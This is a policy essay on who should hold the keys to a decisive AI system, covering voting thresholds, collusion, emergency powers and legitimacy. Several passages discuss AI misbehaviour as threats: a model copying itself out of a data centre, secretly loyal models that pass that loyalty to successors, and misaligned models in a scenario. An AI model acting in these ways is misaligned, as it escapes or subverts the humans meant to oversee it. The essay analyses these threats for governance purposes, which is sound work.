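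Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a much more drastic power behind the bargaining, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It describes a plan in which the chips eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt their work at any time. America's new data centres are in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China's are in Canada.

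Plan A spreads the systems widely, but only Washington and Beijing can stop them, and either can do so alone. If the software covers every registered data centre, an Indian or French company could operate only while both governments allowed it. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

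Canada and Mongolia might also have more power than the plan gives them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. As host states, they could cut the electricity to a superpower's data centres, which would give them unintended stop keys. Friedman also warns that data centres this exposed might invite a pre-emptive attack or be hastily destroyed during a false alarm.

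*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, objects that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes, and that any rule acceptable to either the United States or China is likely to be unacceptable to the other. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better structure, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present. He is probably right that openness would help. But a threat to wreck both economies is useful only in the largest disputes, and most disagreements about AI training would be small. More limited measures would help, such as a right to halt a single data centre for a week while inspectors investigate a complaint.

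### If one project pulls ahead

Dispersal works only while the systems stay roughly equal. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make a sudden lead more dangerous. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal failed and the data centres survived, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also start using every banned technique immediately, because the research is public.

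The victim of the cheating would then have to decide whether to use its stop key. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack. Here it also discourages punishing the cheater, since if China destroyed America's data centres it would lose its own. China would also fall further behind, because under the plan it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the older stocks that would survive. Davidson doubts that a president would give up most of the economy on these terms, and suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but those AI systems would then hold the stop key, and somebody would have to decide what to align them to.

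The arrangement also gets harder as more countries catch up, which is the plan's goal. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe, and could not prevent an intelligence explosion that China and Europe started together. Adding a third power therefore means renegotiating who can shut down whose data centres.

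More projects also mean more chances of disaster. If each independently had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the risk over ten years would be about 18% with two projects and 63% with ten. Each of the ten would have to be about five times safer to bring the risk back to 18%. Open research might provide some of that extra safety, because outsiders could spot dangerous methods. But one reader of the plan objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Stop keys to large data centres would then be useless.

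Plan A does not keep power dispersed for ever, even if everything goes well. In Alexander's account, people give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons in around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Presidents still make policy, but an AI can refuse an order to launch missiles or carry out a coup. Systems that can overrule every president on the use of force are nearly decisive, so whoever sets their values has much of the power the plan was meant to spread.

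Alexander expects each country with AIs to give them its own values, or let companies and individuals do so. The AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining, which would leave a country without AIs unrepresented. If influence were proportional to the computing power projected in the plan for 2040, the United States would have 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%, so the two superpowers together would have a majority.

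## Speed and collusion: how many must agree

Whoever holds the keys, someone has to decide how many holders must agree before the system acts. A ban raises the same question, because governments need a rule for lifting it. Requiring more holders to agree makes abuse harder, but it slows decisions and blocks some that the world may badly need.

### Two costs of a voting rule

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which proposals will come up. The person expects two kinds of cost, which both depend on k, the number of members out of n who must agree. External costs are the harm that the group's decisions do to a member who opposed them. They fall as k rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody would agree to be harmed. Decision costs are the time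 and effort members spend reaching agreement, and these rise with k. The best rule is the value of k at which the sum of the two costs is lowest.

Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. If 80 of 100 members must agree and one demands too much, the others can turn to somebody else. If all 100 must agree, each controls something everyone else needs and so has a reason to hold out. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners could block a change in what someone may build. Winning over four-fifths of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them, because an owner who demands too much may get nothing.

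At the other extreme, any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock think this is worse for the average member than a dictatorship, because every member can harm all the others. By the same reasoning, a 1-of-5 release rule is more dangerous than giving the system to one of the five. Buchanan and Tullock think the right number depends on the harm a decision could do, so they see nothing special about a simple majority. For decisions that could strip people of their property or rights, they would want something close to unanimity.

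Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states and call the harm to outvoted members exploitation costs. They consider every existing voting system unsatisfactory and suggest that quadratic voting could in theory do better. Under quadratic voting, a member pays the square of the number of votes it buys, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A member who cares strongly can outvote several who hardly care, but pays heavily to do so. This would be a poor way to control a decisive system, because anyone who expected to rule the world afterwards would pay almost any price.

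The older theory also fits a decisive system poorly. It assumes that members cannot predict which side they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance where one permanent coalition starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China can already predict many of their disagreements. The theory also counts only harm to members. If five key holders agree to divide the world between them, the theory's external costs are zero because none of the five is exploited, even though people who had no vote are harmed. Unanimity protects each key holder from the other four, but it protects outsiders only if at least one holder would refuse to harm them.

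### The rules states have chosen

Majority voting is the most common rule in international organisations. Sommerer and Tallberg (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, cite a count by the political scientists Blake and Payton of 266 organisations founded since 1944. Of these, 118 chose majority voting (about 45%), 92 chose unanimity (about 35%) and 47 chose weighted voting (about 20%). The other nine did not specify a rule when they were founded.

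Security organisations tend to require unanimous decisions. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, dealing with security raises the chance of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points. That chance falls from around a half with about five founders to close to zero with more than forty. Governments evidently dislike being outvoted on their own survival but accept that forty vetoes would be unworkable.

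Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, finds that voting rules are strictest for decisions about money, security or amendments. Amending the rules of the International Monetary Fund takes 85% of the votes, so the United States is the only country that can block a change by itself. ITER, the international fusion project, includes the United States, China, Russia, India, the European Union and others. The EU has about 45% of the votes and each of the other members about 10%, but the budget, the choice of director and the admission of new members all require unanimity. So rivals can share control of an advanced technology under a strict rule. However, a fusion reactor cannot overpower a country's army, and decisions about it do not have to be made overnight.

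Unanimity also helps secure compliance. No outside power can force a sovereign state to follow a vote it lost, so the voting rule has to produce decisions that states will carry out willingly. Maggi and Morelli show in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that when decisions can't be enforced, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A decisive AI system could enforce the majority's decision on the minority. This would remove one practical reason for unanimity, but give each holder a much stronger reason to want a veto.

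The right to leave would no longer protect a holder either. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find that exit clauses are more common in organisations that use majority or weighted voting. They see these clauses as insurance for weak states, which can leave if other members start to exploit them. A country that left a body controlling a decisive AI system would give up its key but remain within the system's reach.

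Formal rules do not show how organisations decide in practice. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in decisions by consensus. Gould considers this a move towards greater opacity. Members who expect to lose a vote often stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed or gave in. Cryptographic keys could improve on this because they can record who consented.

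### Five holders and one proposal

Suppose five parties hold release keys. Each has a 90% chance of backing a justified action and a 20% chance of backing an abusive one, and they decide independently. If all five must agree, 59% of justified actions pass (as in the earlier example of a great-power club) and 0.03% of abusive ones do. If three are enough, 99% of justified actions pass, but so do 5.8% of abusive ones.

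The holders may not be independent, though. Suppose 5% of abusive actions serve the interests of all five holders, who then all back them, and the holders decide independently on the rest, as before. Abusive actions then pass 5.0% of the time under unanimity, up from 0.03%, and 10.5% of the time under a three-of-five rule.

| Rule | Justified actions that pass | Abusive actions that pass if holders are independent | Abusive actions that pass with a 5% chance of a shared interest |
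|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

If the holders are independent, moving from three of five to unanimity makes abuse about 180 times rarer. With a 5% chance of a shared interest, the same change only halves the risk, and no threshold can bring it below 5%. If added holders share the interest too, even an 8-of-10 rule would let through 5.0% of abusive actions. Choosing holders with less in common can help more than adding holders. If the founders chose five holders whose chance of a shared interest was 1% instead of 5%, the risk under a four-of-five rule would drop from 5.6% to 1.7%, without blocking any more justified actions.

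If justified and abusive proposals come up equally often, the same figures imply that unanimity is better than four of five only when an abusive action does more than about fifty times as much harm as blocking a justified one. That is conceivable for a decisive system, because a seizure of power could be permanent. But the harm from failing to stop a misaligned AI could be permanent too. If the two errors are about equally bad, three of five is the best of these rules.

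These probabilities are invented, and a real schemer would design the proposal to suit the holders it needed rather than leave the outcome to chance. Holders who are alike do have one advantage, since they will more often agree about a real emergency. Ideally, the holders would recognise the same dangers without standing to profit from the same crimes.

That combination may be hard to find. Sommerer and Tallberg studied twenty international organisations from 1980 to 2015 and found that those whose members wanted different things adopted fewer decisions, especially when they needed unanimity. Organisations with more members also adopted fewer decisions. The evidence concerns routine policy rather than emergencies, but it suggests that a varied group should not require unanimity. The study found no support for the idea that a dominant member makes agreement easier, which weakens one argument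 for an American-led coalition.

### Which holders would give way together

Some holders may follow a leader, as several founders of Intelsat for AGI might follow the United States. Suppose that in the five-holder model, two holders always vote with a third. If three of five must agree, that third holder can pass anything, so abusive actions succeed 20% of the time, the same as if the leader held the only key. Requiring four of five reduces the figure to about 7%, and requiring unanimity reduces it to 0.8%. A group with a dominant member therefore needs a higher threshold than a group of equals.

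American developers have a similar weakness, because they compete for customers but depend on the same government and many of the same chip suppliers. Shareholders have an even more obvious common interest, since they all benefit from anything that raises the company's profits.

The United States and China have little in common, but if they were the only two holders, they could still agree to divide the world between them. Adding India and Brazil would do more to prevent this than adding Britain and France, because India and Brazil would be more likely to lose from such a division. In general, the most useful holder to add is one that the existing holders would be likely to harm.

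In a body of all states with a two-thirds rule, an abuse would have to appeal to 129 governments with very different interests, unless somebody bought many votes. Citizens chosen by lot come closest to the independent holders in the model, though giving them all the same briefing would make them less independent.

### The price of a conspiracy

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps explain how much it would cost to buy a group of key holders. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as roads and peace, which benefit everybody, or with private ones, such as money and monopolies. A leader who needs only a dozen generals can pay them, but one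 who needs ten million supporters cannot make them all rich, so it is cheaper to govern reasonably well.

In a key arrangement, the holders are the selectorate and the threshold is the size of the winning coalition. Suppose that conspirators could use a decisive system to take $1 trillion a year, less than 1% of what the world produces. Three holders would get $333 billion each. If a citizens' assembly of 100 required 67 members to agree, each of the 67 would still get about $15 billion. The bribe becomes trivial, at around $240 a head, only when the coalition must include a majority of the world's people.

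Bribing a hundred key holders is not too expensive if the prize is control of the world. A large assembly is protected because the briber has to approach 67 people without any of them reporting it. This protection depends on members having somewhere safe to report an offer and on somebody outside being able to act on the report.

In the theory, supporters also accept less when the leader can easily replace them. If three of five holders must agree, two conspirators need only one more and can choose among three. Each of those three knows that if they refuse, the plot may go ahead without them and leave them with nothing. If all five must agree, the last holder to join can demand an enormous share, so the holding out that delays good decisions can also wreck a conspiracy.

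Governments add a further difficulty, because a person casts each government's vote. A plot might be disastrous for Japan but very good for its prime minister, in which case the other conspirators need to win over only one politician. Requiring a parliament to approve the most important releases would force them to win over more people, but it would add days or weeks and could expose secrets.

### When AI replaces the accomplices

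In most coups, the plotters also need many people who hold no formal power. Soldiers must follow orders, and officials must keep the country running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had the support of the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers. Developers or governments might build AI systems loyal to the head of an institution rather than to its rules. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty that tests do not reveal. Or a small group might have exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

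Secret loyalties are the most serious of these for shared keys, because they make the vote irrelevant. Five holders could unanimously release a system they all believed was neutral, and it could then obey only one of them. If that system helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A secretly loyal AI model that advised all five could also influence every vote, so the holders, like a citizens' assembly, need advice from different systems. They should also let each other's experts inspect the decisive system before release.

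More capable AI would, on balance, make collusion easier. It increases the prize and reduces the number of accomplices needed. It might also help conspirators trust each other. People who seize power together often turn on one another afterwards, and a key holder who expects this has good reason to refuse to join. But if the conspirators could align the system to enforce their agreed shares, and verify that they had done so, the weaker partners would have less to fear.

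Capable AI could also help to prevent plots by detecting them or refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI not to assist with coups, and to audit it for hidden loyalties. Such training would restore a check like the soldiers' refusal in 1991. But enough key holders could vote to retrain the system, so this check is only as secure as the rule for changing it. Retraining should need at least as many keys as any release, and preferably the consent of someone the holders might otherwise use the system against.

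Power can also concentrate in a small group without anyone plotting to seize it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a leading American developer discovers signs that its best model is misaligned. In one of the two endings, a committee of company executives and government officials slows the project down and builds a safe superintelligence aligned to the committee, which gives its members power over everyone else. They release a version to the public and allow a mostly fair election in 2028. *AI 2027* suggests that this arrangement could not last and that the committee would eventually have to surrender its power or use it against democracy, with both outcomes possible.

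Each step in this scenario is believable, though the scenario is not evidence of how likely the outcome is. In an emergency, the people already involved are the natural ones to put in charge, so a safety committee could become a government without anyone being bribed. Anyone who sets up such a committee should decide beforehand who will take over from it and when.

### Seconds, days and months

Some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for any group to vote. An AI copying itself out of a data centre might finish before anyone has read the alarm. The holders can only agree in advance on conditions that trigger an automatic halt, or authorise someone on duty to order one. The developer's engineers are best placed to handle such halts, and they could do so equally well whether the system's owner has two members or 193. The need for very fast halts is therefore not a reason to limit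 the number of holders.

Small groups have a real advantage when a decision must be made within an hour or two. Suppose thieves have stolen the weights and are about to run them. Two presidents or six chief executives could confer by telephone, while nine governments might manage it with preparation. A larger body would have to keep delegates permanently on call. The UN Charter requires Security Council members to have a representative at headquarters at all times, although prompt attendance has not prevented deadlock. Delegates could vote within the hour if their governments had told them beforehand what to do in the most likely emergencies.

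Getting information to the key holders may take longer than their vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. Alerts about a decisive AI system should instead go directly to every key holder, because a host state or developer that relayed them could hold back a warning about its own conduct.

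Deploying a new model can usually wait several days. In that time, a vote could be held by allied governments, an elected council of a world body, or a citizens' assembly whose members already knew the subject. A company's board would have to decide on behalf of its shareholders, because Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting.

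Slower groups can also gain time by starting earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows any of a list of worrying abilities. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause. An assembly could use that gap to hear witnesses while the developers were still training and testing. This works only if progress is gradual enough for warnings to come before a pause is needed, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers.

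A few governments or companies would need months to write a charter setting out what the system is aligned to and who may amend it. Nearly 200 states would probably need longer, judging by the nine years they spent negotiating the Law of the Sea, and a worldwide referendum would be at least as slow. States or publics could still approve a charter if they began years before anyone had a decisive system. If they waited until an intelligence explosion was under way, the people running the project building the system would have to write the charter for them.

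Speed is thus a weaker argument for giving the keys to a small club, or to the developers, than it first appears. Nobody can vote in seconds, and most groups could find a way to decide within days. A small group has the greatest advantage in emergencies that last minutes or hours and require the system to act rather than stop.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

The usual remedy for a slow group is to let an executive act at once and answer for it later. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American government project, either technical staff or senior leaders can order an emergency pause. Training a new model or giving a system wider permissions needs approval from a board of technical experts with authority from Congress. This division is sensible because a mistaken pause can usually be undone the next day.

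Later review is much less useful when the executive can take irreversible actions, such as releasing the weights. Even when an action can be reversed, the executive has a head start and often controls the evidence the review depends on.

The war in Libya shows how this can go wrong, even with experienced institutions. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including those of Russia and China. NATO members then disagreed about who should run the campaign, and Turkey, hoping to restrain France, used the alliance's consensus rule to block its planning for a time. After NATO took command, the bombing continued until Muammar Gaddafi's government had fallen. Russia and China complained that this went far beyond the mandate, but the authorisation had no end date, and cancelling it required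 a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

Washington did have a deadline under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them after sixty days unless Congress approves or extends the period. The Obama administration argued that its part in the bombing was too limited to count as hostilities, and carried on. In June the House of Representatives rejected a resolution to authorise the operation and, on the same day, a bill to restrict its funding, so it neither approved the action nor stopped it.

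An executive in charge of a decisive system should therefore have permissions that expire unless the holders renew them, like the Director-General's thirty-day powers in the MIRI draft. The machines should enforce the expiry so that it does not depend on the executive's reading of the rules. If the keys worked as intended, the system would stop an operation when its authorisation ran out. A rule that makes approval easier as time passes, like Intelsat's sixty-day rule, has the opposite effect because those in favour only have to wait.

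Expiry dates are not enough, because thirty days of unrestricted command over such a system might be long enough to abolish the review. The holders also need to limit what the executive may do during that time. It could be free to halt the system, isolate a data centre or restore an earlier version, but it should have no emergency power to change the alignment, copy the weights, alter the roster or use force against a key holder.

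That leaves emergencies in which only the system can respond quickly enough, such as an attack by a rival AI. Buchanan and Tullock observe that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the time and effort of reaching a decision were all that mattered. A single emergency commander comes close to that, but a plot to misuse the system would then need only one person. A safer arrangement would put five duty officers from rival holders in the same building and let any three approve a narrow, temporary response. They could decide in minutes, though they would be easier to deceive or threaten than the governments that sent them.

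## Legitimacy: who is entitled to decide

Duty officers who can stop an attack within minutes may still have no right to give orders to the rest of the world. "Legitimacy" can mean this right to rule. It can also mean that people believe in a regime's authority, which is how the sociologist Max Weber used the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both meanings.

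The distinction between acceptance and legitimacy matters here because whoever commands a decisive system could use it to win people over. Acceptance still carries some weight. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, argues that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use force against them. But that licence means little if the AI wrote the arguments that persuaded them. Acceptance is therefore most meaningful before the system is decisive, while people can still refuse.

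Suppose nine democracies control a decisive system and would probably use it well, curing diseases, preventing wars and leaving other countries alone. Nobody asked the other nine-tenths of humanity, and most have never accepted the arrangement. Whether these democracies have a right to rule depends on where such a right comes from.

### Consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can be subjected to another's political power without their own consent. By that standard, the club has no right to rule those outside it. Locke also allowed tacit consent, which people give by staying in a country and using its roads. David Hume answered that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language is hardly free to leave. Nobody could move beyond the reach of a decisive AI system, so staying would not show consent.

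Governments could consent on their citizens' behalf by signing a treaty, which would be a reason to give control to a body open to all states. But a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what the population wants, and a small country could hardly refuse a treaty offered by people who already controlled a decisive AI system.

Immanuel Kant and John Rawls asked instead what reasonable people would agree to. The club does better on this test, since many people would prefer it to a race or a single dictator, though probably not if they could never remove it. The philosopher John Simmons objects that such arguments show only that an institution is worth having, and it has a right to be obeyed only if people actually consent. This seems true of the club. It may be justified in preventing something worse, but outsiders do not owe it obedience.

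### Everyone the decision could affect

Another view is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The best-known defence, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* by the political theorist Robert Goodin (2007), begins with the problem that a group cannot vote on who its members are, because it needs members before it can vote. Nationality is an imperfect way to settle membership. For example, a fishing quota binds only a country's own fishermen, but it also affects foreigners who fish the same waters.

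Giving votes only to the people a decision actually affects does not work either, because who is affected depends on the result. If key holders vote on whether to seize Chile's copper mines, a yes would affect Chileans badly and a no might not affect them at all, so nobody could tell before the vote whether Chileans should take part. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any outcome could affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impractical and suggests that outsiders could instead be compensated for harm under international law.

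One decision about the alignment of a decisive AI system could change everybody's life, so it is natural to conclude that everybody should have a vote on it, even though a worldwide vote would be absurd for most laws. Compensating people for harm would be a poor substitute for a vote, because no court could make the system's commander pay.

A rival principle gives votes to everyone whom the rules bind, and it leads to the same answer here because whoever commands the system could bind anyone. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that national electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours, but that states now affect and regulate many people far away. He suggests that distant people could vote on particular kinds of law, much as federations divide subjects between levels of government. Similarly, everyone could have a say over what a decisive system is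 aligned to without voting on each experiment.

The club fails this test however well it behaves. But the principle does not settle how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask which interests count and whether an effect must be actual, probable or possible. If a right to vote comes from having something at stake, people with more at stake might deserve more votes. Equal votes seem a sensible approximation when everyone's life and liberty are at risk. Measuring stakes would also give powerful states a reason to exaggerate theirs.

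### Good results

The club's strongest case for legitimacy rests on the view that a right to rule comes from ruling well. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their contribution to happiness. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. The view would give the keys to whoever would use them best, however few they were.

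One objection is that good results overall do not help the people who lose out. Another, as the philosopher David Estlund points out, is that knowing best does not give someone authority over others. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no right to lock the patient's fridge. Raz's argument also requires people to be able to judge the authority's record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that they may be unable to do this if the authority is a superintelligence. Rost is writing about an AI that governs, but a club advised by a superintelligence might be almost as hard to judge.

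The claim to know best also tends to come from people who want the power. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

Judging by results can also favour a large group. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time, so the theorem supports a large electorate only if its members are well informed and think for themselves.

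Philosophers have also asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when many lives are at risk, the evidence about what to do is clear, and democracy is failing to act. An escaping AI might meet these conditions, which would support letting engineers halt it. The same argument would not support choosing a decisive system's values undemocratically, because nobody has comparably clear evidence about which values are right.

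Even if the club behaved perfectly, outsiders would still depend on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, since a master who never mistreats a servant is still free to do so. The most promising defence of the club treats it as a trustee. Rost describes a theory in which the governed need not choose their trustee if it acts in their interest and they can revoke its authority. On this view, the club could be legitimate for a time if outsiders could actually end its mandate.

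### Counting people in powers of ten

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's note that a democratic coalition would secure most of the benefit of including everyone. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people takes eight tenfold increases, and going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The benefit they are counting is moral diversity, which they value because it makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful and because people with different views can then compromise.

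The arithmetic is about right. The nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI have a combined population of about 770 million, which is 8.9 orders of magnitude above a single ruler, and including everyone would bring the total to 9.9. But orders of magnitude are a strange way to value representation, because replacing a dictator with a committee of ten counts for about as much as adding seven and a half billion people to the coalition.

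The value of including someone also depends on when they join. Nigeria's roughly 240 million people would add more than eight orders of magnitude if they were the first to replace a dictator, but about 0.01 if they joined after everyone else.

The count is also a problem for MacAskill and Hadshar's own proposal. An elected American government represents about 349 million people, or 8.5 orders of magnitude, and including eight allies would add only about a third of an order of magnitude. If adding a full order of magnitude is too little to justify including the rest of the world, adding a third of one is a poor reason to include the allies.

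Their better reason is that the allies could stop an American leader from becoming a dictator. But this protection depends on how many leaders can refuse, regardless of how many citizens each represents.

The citizens of the coalition's nine countries are far from a random sample of humanity, which weakens the case for counting them in powers of ten. Hindus, for example, make up about 15% of the world's people but less than 1% of the coalition's. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would almost certainly include someone with any given moral view that 1% of humanity shares, and adding millions more would change little. If diversity is the aim, a worldwide lottery of a thousand people may therefore do better than a coalition of 770 million.

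Someone left out could also reply that fairness is separate from diversity, and that their claim to a say does not shrink because others already have one. After the Reform Act of 1832, about 800,000 people could vote in a United Kingdom of 24 million. That was already four-fifths of the way from a single king to including everyone, if counted in powers of ten, but the workers who campaigned for the vote over the following decades did not think the matter was nearly settled. Goodin recalls that the middle classes, once they had the vote, were in no hurry to extend it. A coalition that promised to widen its membership later could be just as slow to do so.

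MacAskill and Hadshar are more convincing when they argue that demanding global democracy could lead the United States to act alone. Avoiding a dictatorship is probably the most important step. That is a good reason to accept a coalition for now, but it does not give the coalition a right to rule everyone else.

### Where the 64% comes from

MacAskill and Hadshar also suggest that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the eight surveyed countries they think most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

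The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out the survey in 2023. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* gives a much lower overall figure, a median of 31% across the same 24 countries. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. MacAskill and Hadshar do not explain their 64%, but weighting each country by population gives a similar figure, because India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries.

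Weighting by population is reasonable if the question is what would happen under one person, one vote, but it makes the answer depend heavily on one country. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) allows a check, because it gives separate results by country on support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts.

| Approval of a strong leader | Median country | Weighted by population |
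|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries | 26% | about 48% |
| The 23 countries other than India | 25% | about 34% |
| Eight likely members | 23% | about 26% |

Median approval is nearly the same among likely members as among other countries, though approval is higher in South Korea (35%), Japan (33%) and Britain (31%), all likely members, than in France (12%) or Sweden (5%), which are not.

The question was also about governing the respondent's own country. Someone who would like a strong leader in Delhi has no obvious reason to want one in Washington who rules the world. Many people also approve of more than one system. In India, 67% approved of a strong leader and 79% of representative democracy, so at least 46% approved of both. The survey shows weaker attachment to checks on power in some large countries, which is a fair concern, but it is poor evidence that a world body would choose a dictator.

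### Those who cannot hold a key

MacAskill and Hadshar point out that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings whose interests matter, because most are not yet born, and that animals and possibly digital minds would also be left out. They conclude that global democracy would be little better than a coalition in this respect. That is true, but it does not justify excluding the billions of living people who could take part.

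Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, calls the neglect of future people democracy's "presentist bias". Only people alive now vote, although many of the burdens fall on later generations. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, replies that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require giving them a say. One argument for this view is that our choices change who will be born. A future person therefore cannot complain that a different choice would have made their life better, because under that choice they would not have existed. Even so, it seems wrong to fix a decisive system's values for ever, no matter who is born under it.

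Someone could hold a key on behalf of future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. A commissioner with a veto would be more useful, but whoever appointed them would in effect gain a second key. A safer way to protect future people is to leave them able to change what people decide now. MacAskill and Hadshar similarly want the first arrangement to be temporary, because people could design a better one after more thought and with AI's help.

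Animals also need someone to represent their interests. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and a decisive system could end factory farming or greatly expand it. Animals will never be able to correct a bad decision themselves, so leaving the question open helps them only if some later key holder cares about them.

If any AI systems turn out to have interests that matter, they might be able to speak for themselves. But their developers could have trained them to say what the key holders wanted to hear, so the systems would need independent advocates at least until outsiders could test whether their stated wishes were their own.

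### Whom people trust

There is less evidence on actual acceptance, and none of it concerns a decisive AI system. Forethought summarises a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) of people who work at international organisations. Respondents considered an organisation more legitimate if its members came from one region rather than the whole world, if groups other than governments had access, and if diplomats deliberated. They also thought that regional organisations solved problems better and that consensus rules made problems harder to solve.

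This is weak evidence for preferring a coalition to a universal body, because a regional organisation mostly makes rules for its own members, whereas the coalition could overrule everyone else. The respondents were also insiders rather than the people who live with an organisation's decisions. Their support for outside access and deliberation is easier to apply, because any group of key holders could adopt both.

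Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a larger survey, covering 25 countries, on whom the public trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Distrust of the United States (48%) and China (60%) was more common than trust. People trusted their own governments slightly more than the EU, with a median of 55% and a high of 89% in India, according to IT-Online.

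These answers are about regulating AI, a much smaller power than commanding a system that could overrule governments. They still suggest that a coalition led by the United States would start with little public trust abroad, and that a club of two would start with even less. A median of 48% trusted the EU in the surveyed countries outside it, so its good result does not come only from its own citizens' loyalty.

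Many Americans don't trust their own institutions either. In a later Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Neither an American government project nor a consortium of American developers could assume public support at home.

If every government held a key, each person would have one key holder they were inclined to trust and 192 others, including some they strongly distrusted. So even if people mostly trust their own governments, this may not be the most acceptable arrangement. Pew's figures do not measure whether people would accept it.

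## What excluded states would do

A government without a key can accept the arrangement, bargain for a place in it, build a rival system, steal the model weights or sabotage the data centres. Most would have to accept, because they lack the means to do anything else. The danger comes from the dozen or so that could build, steal or destroy a system. Their choice would depend largely on what they expect to happen to them as outsiders.

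### When a rival is worth building

Suppose a state values controlling its own decisive system at 100 and being an outsider at 10, and that trying to build a system uses resources it values at 15. If it fails, it remains an outsider and has lost those resources. Trying is worthwhile if the 90-point gain multiplied by the chance of success is more than 15, so the state builds if its chance is better than one in six.

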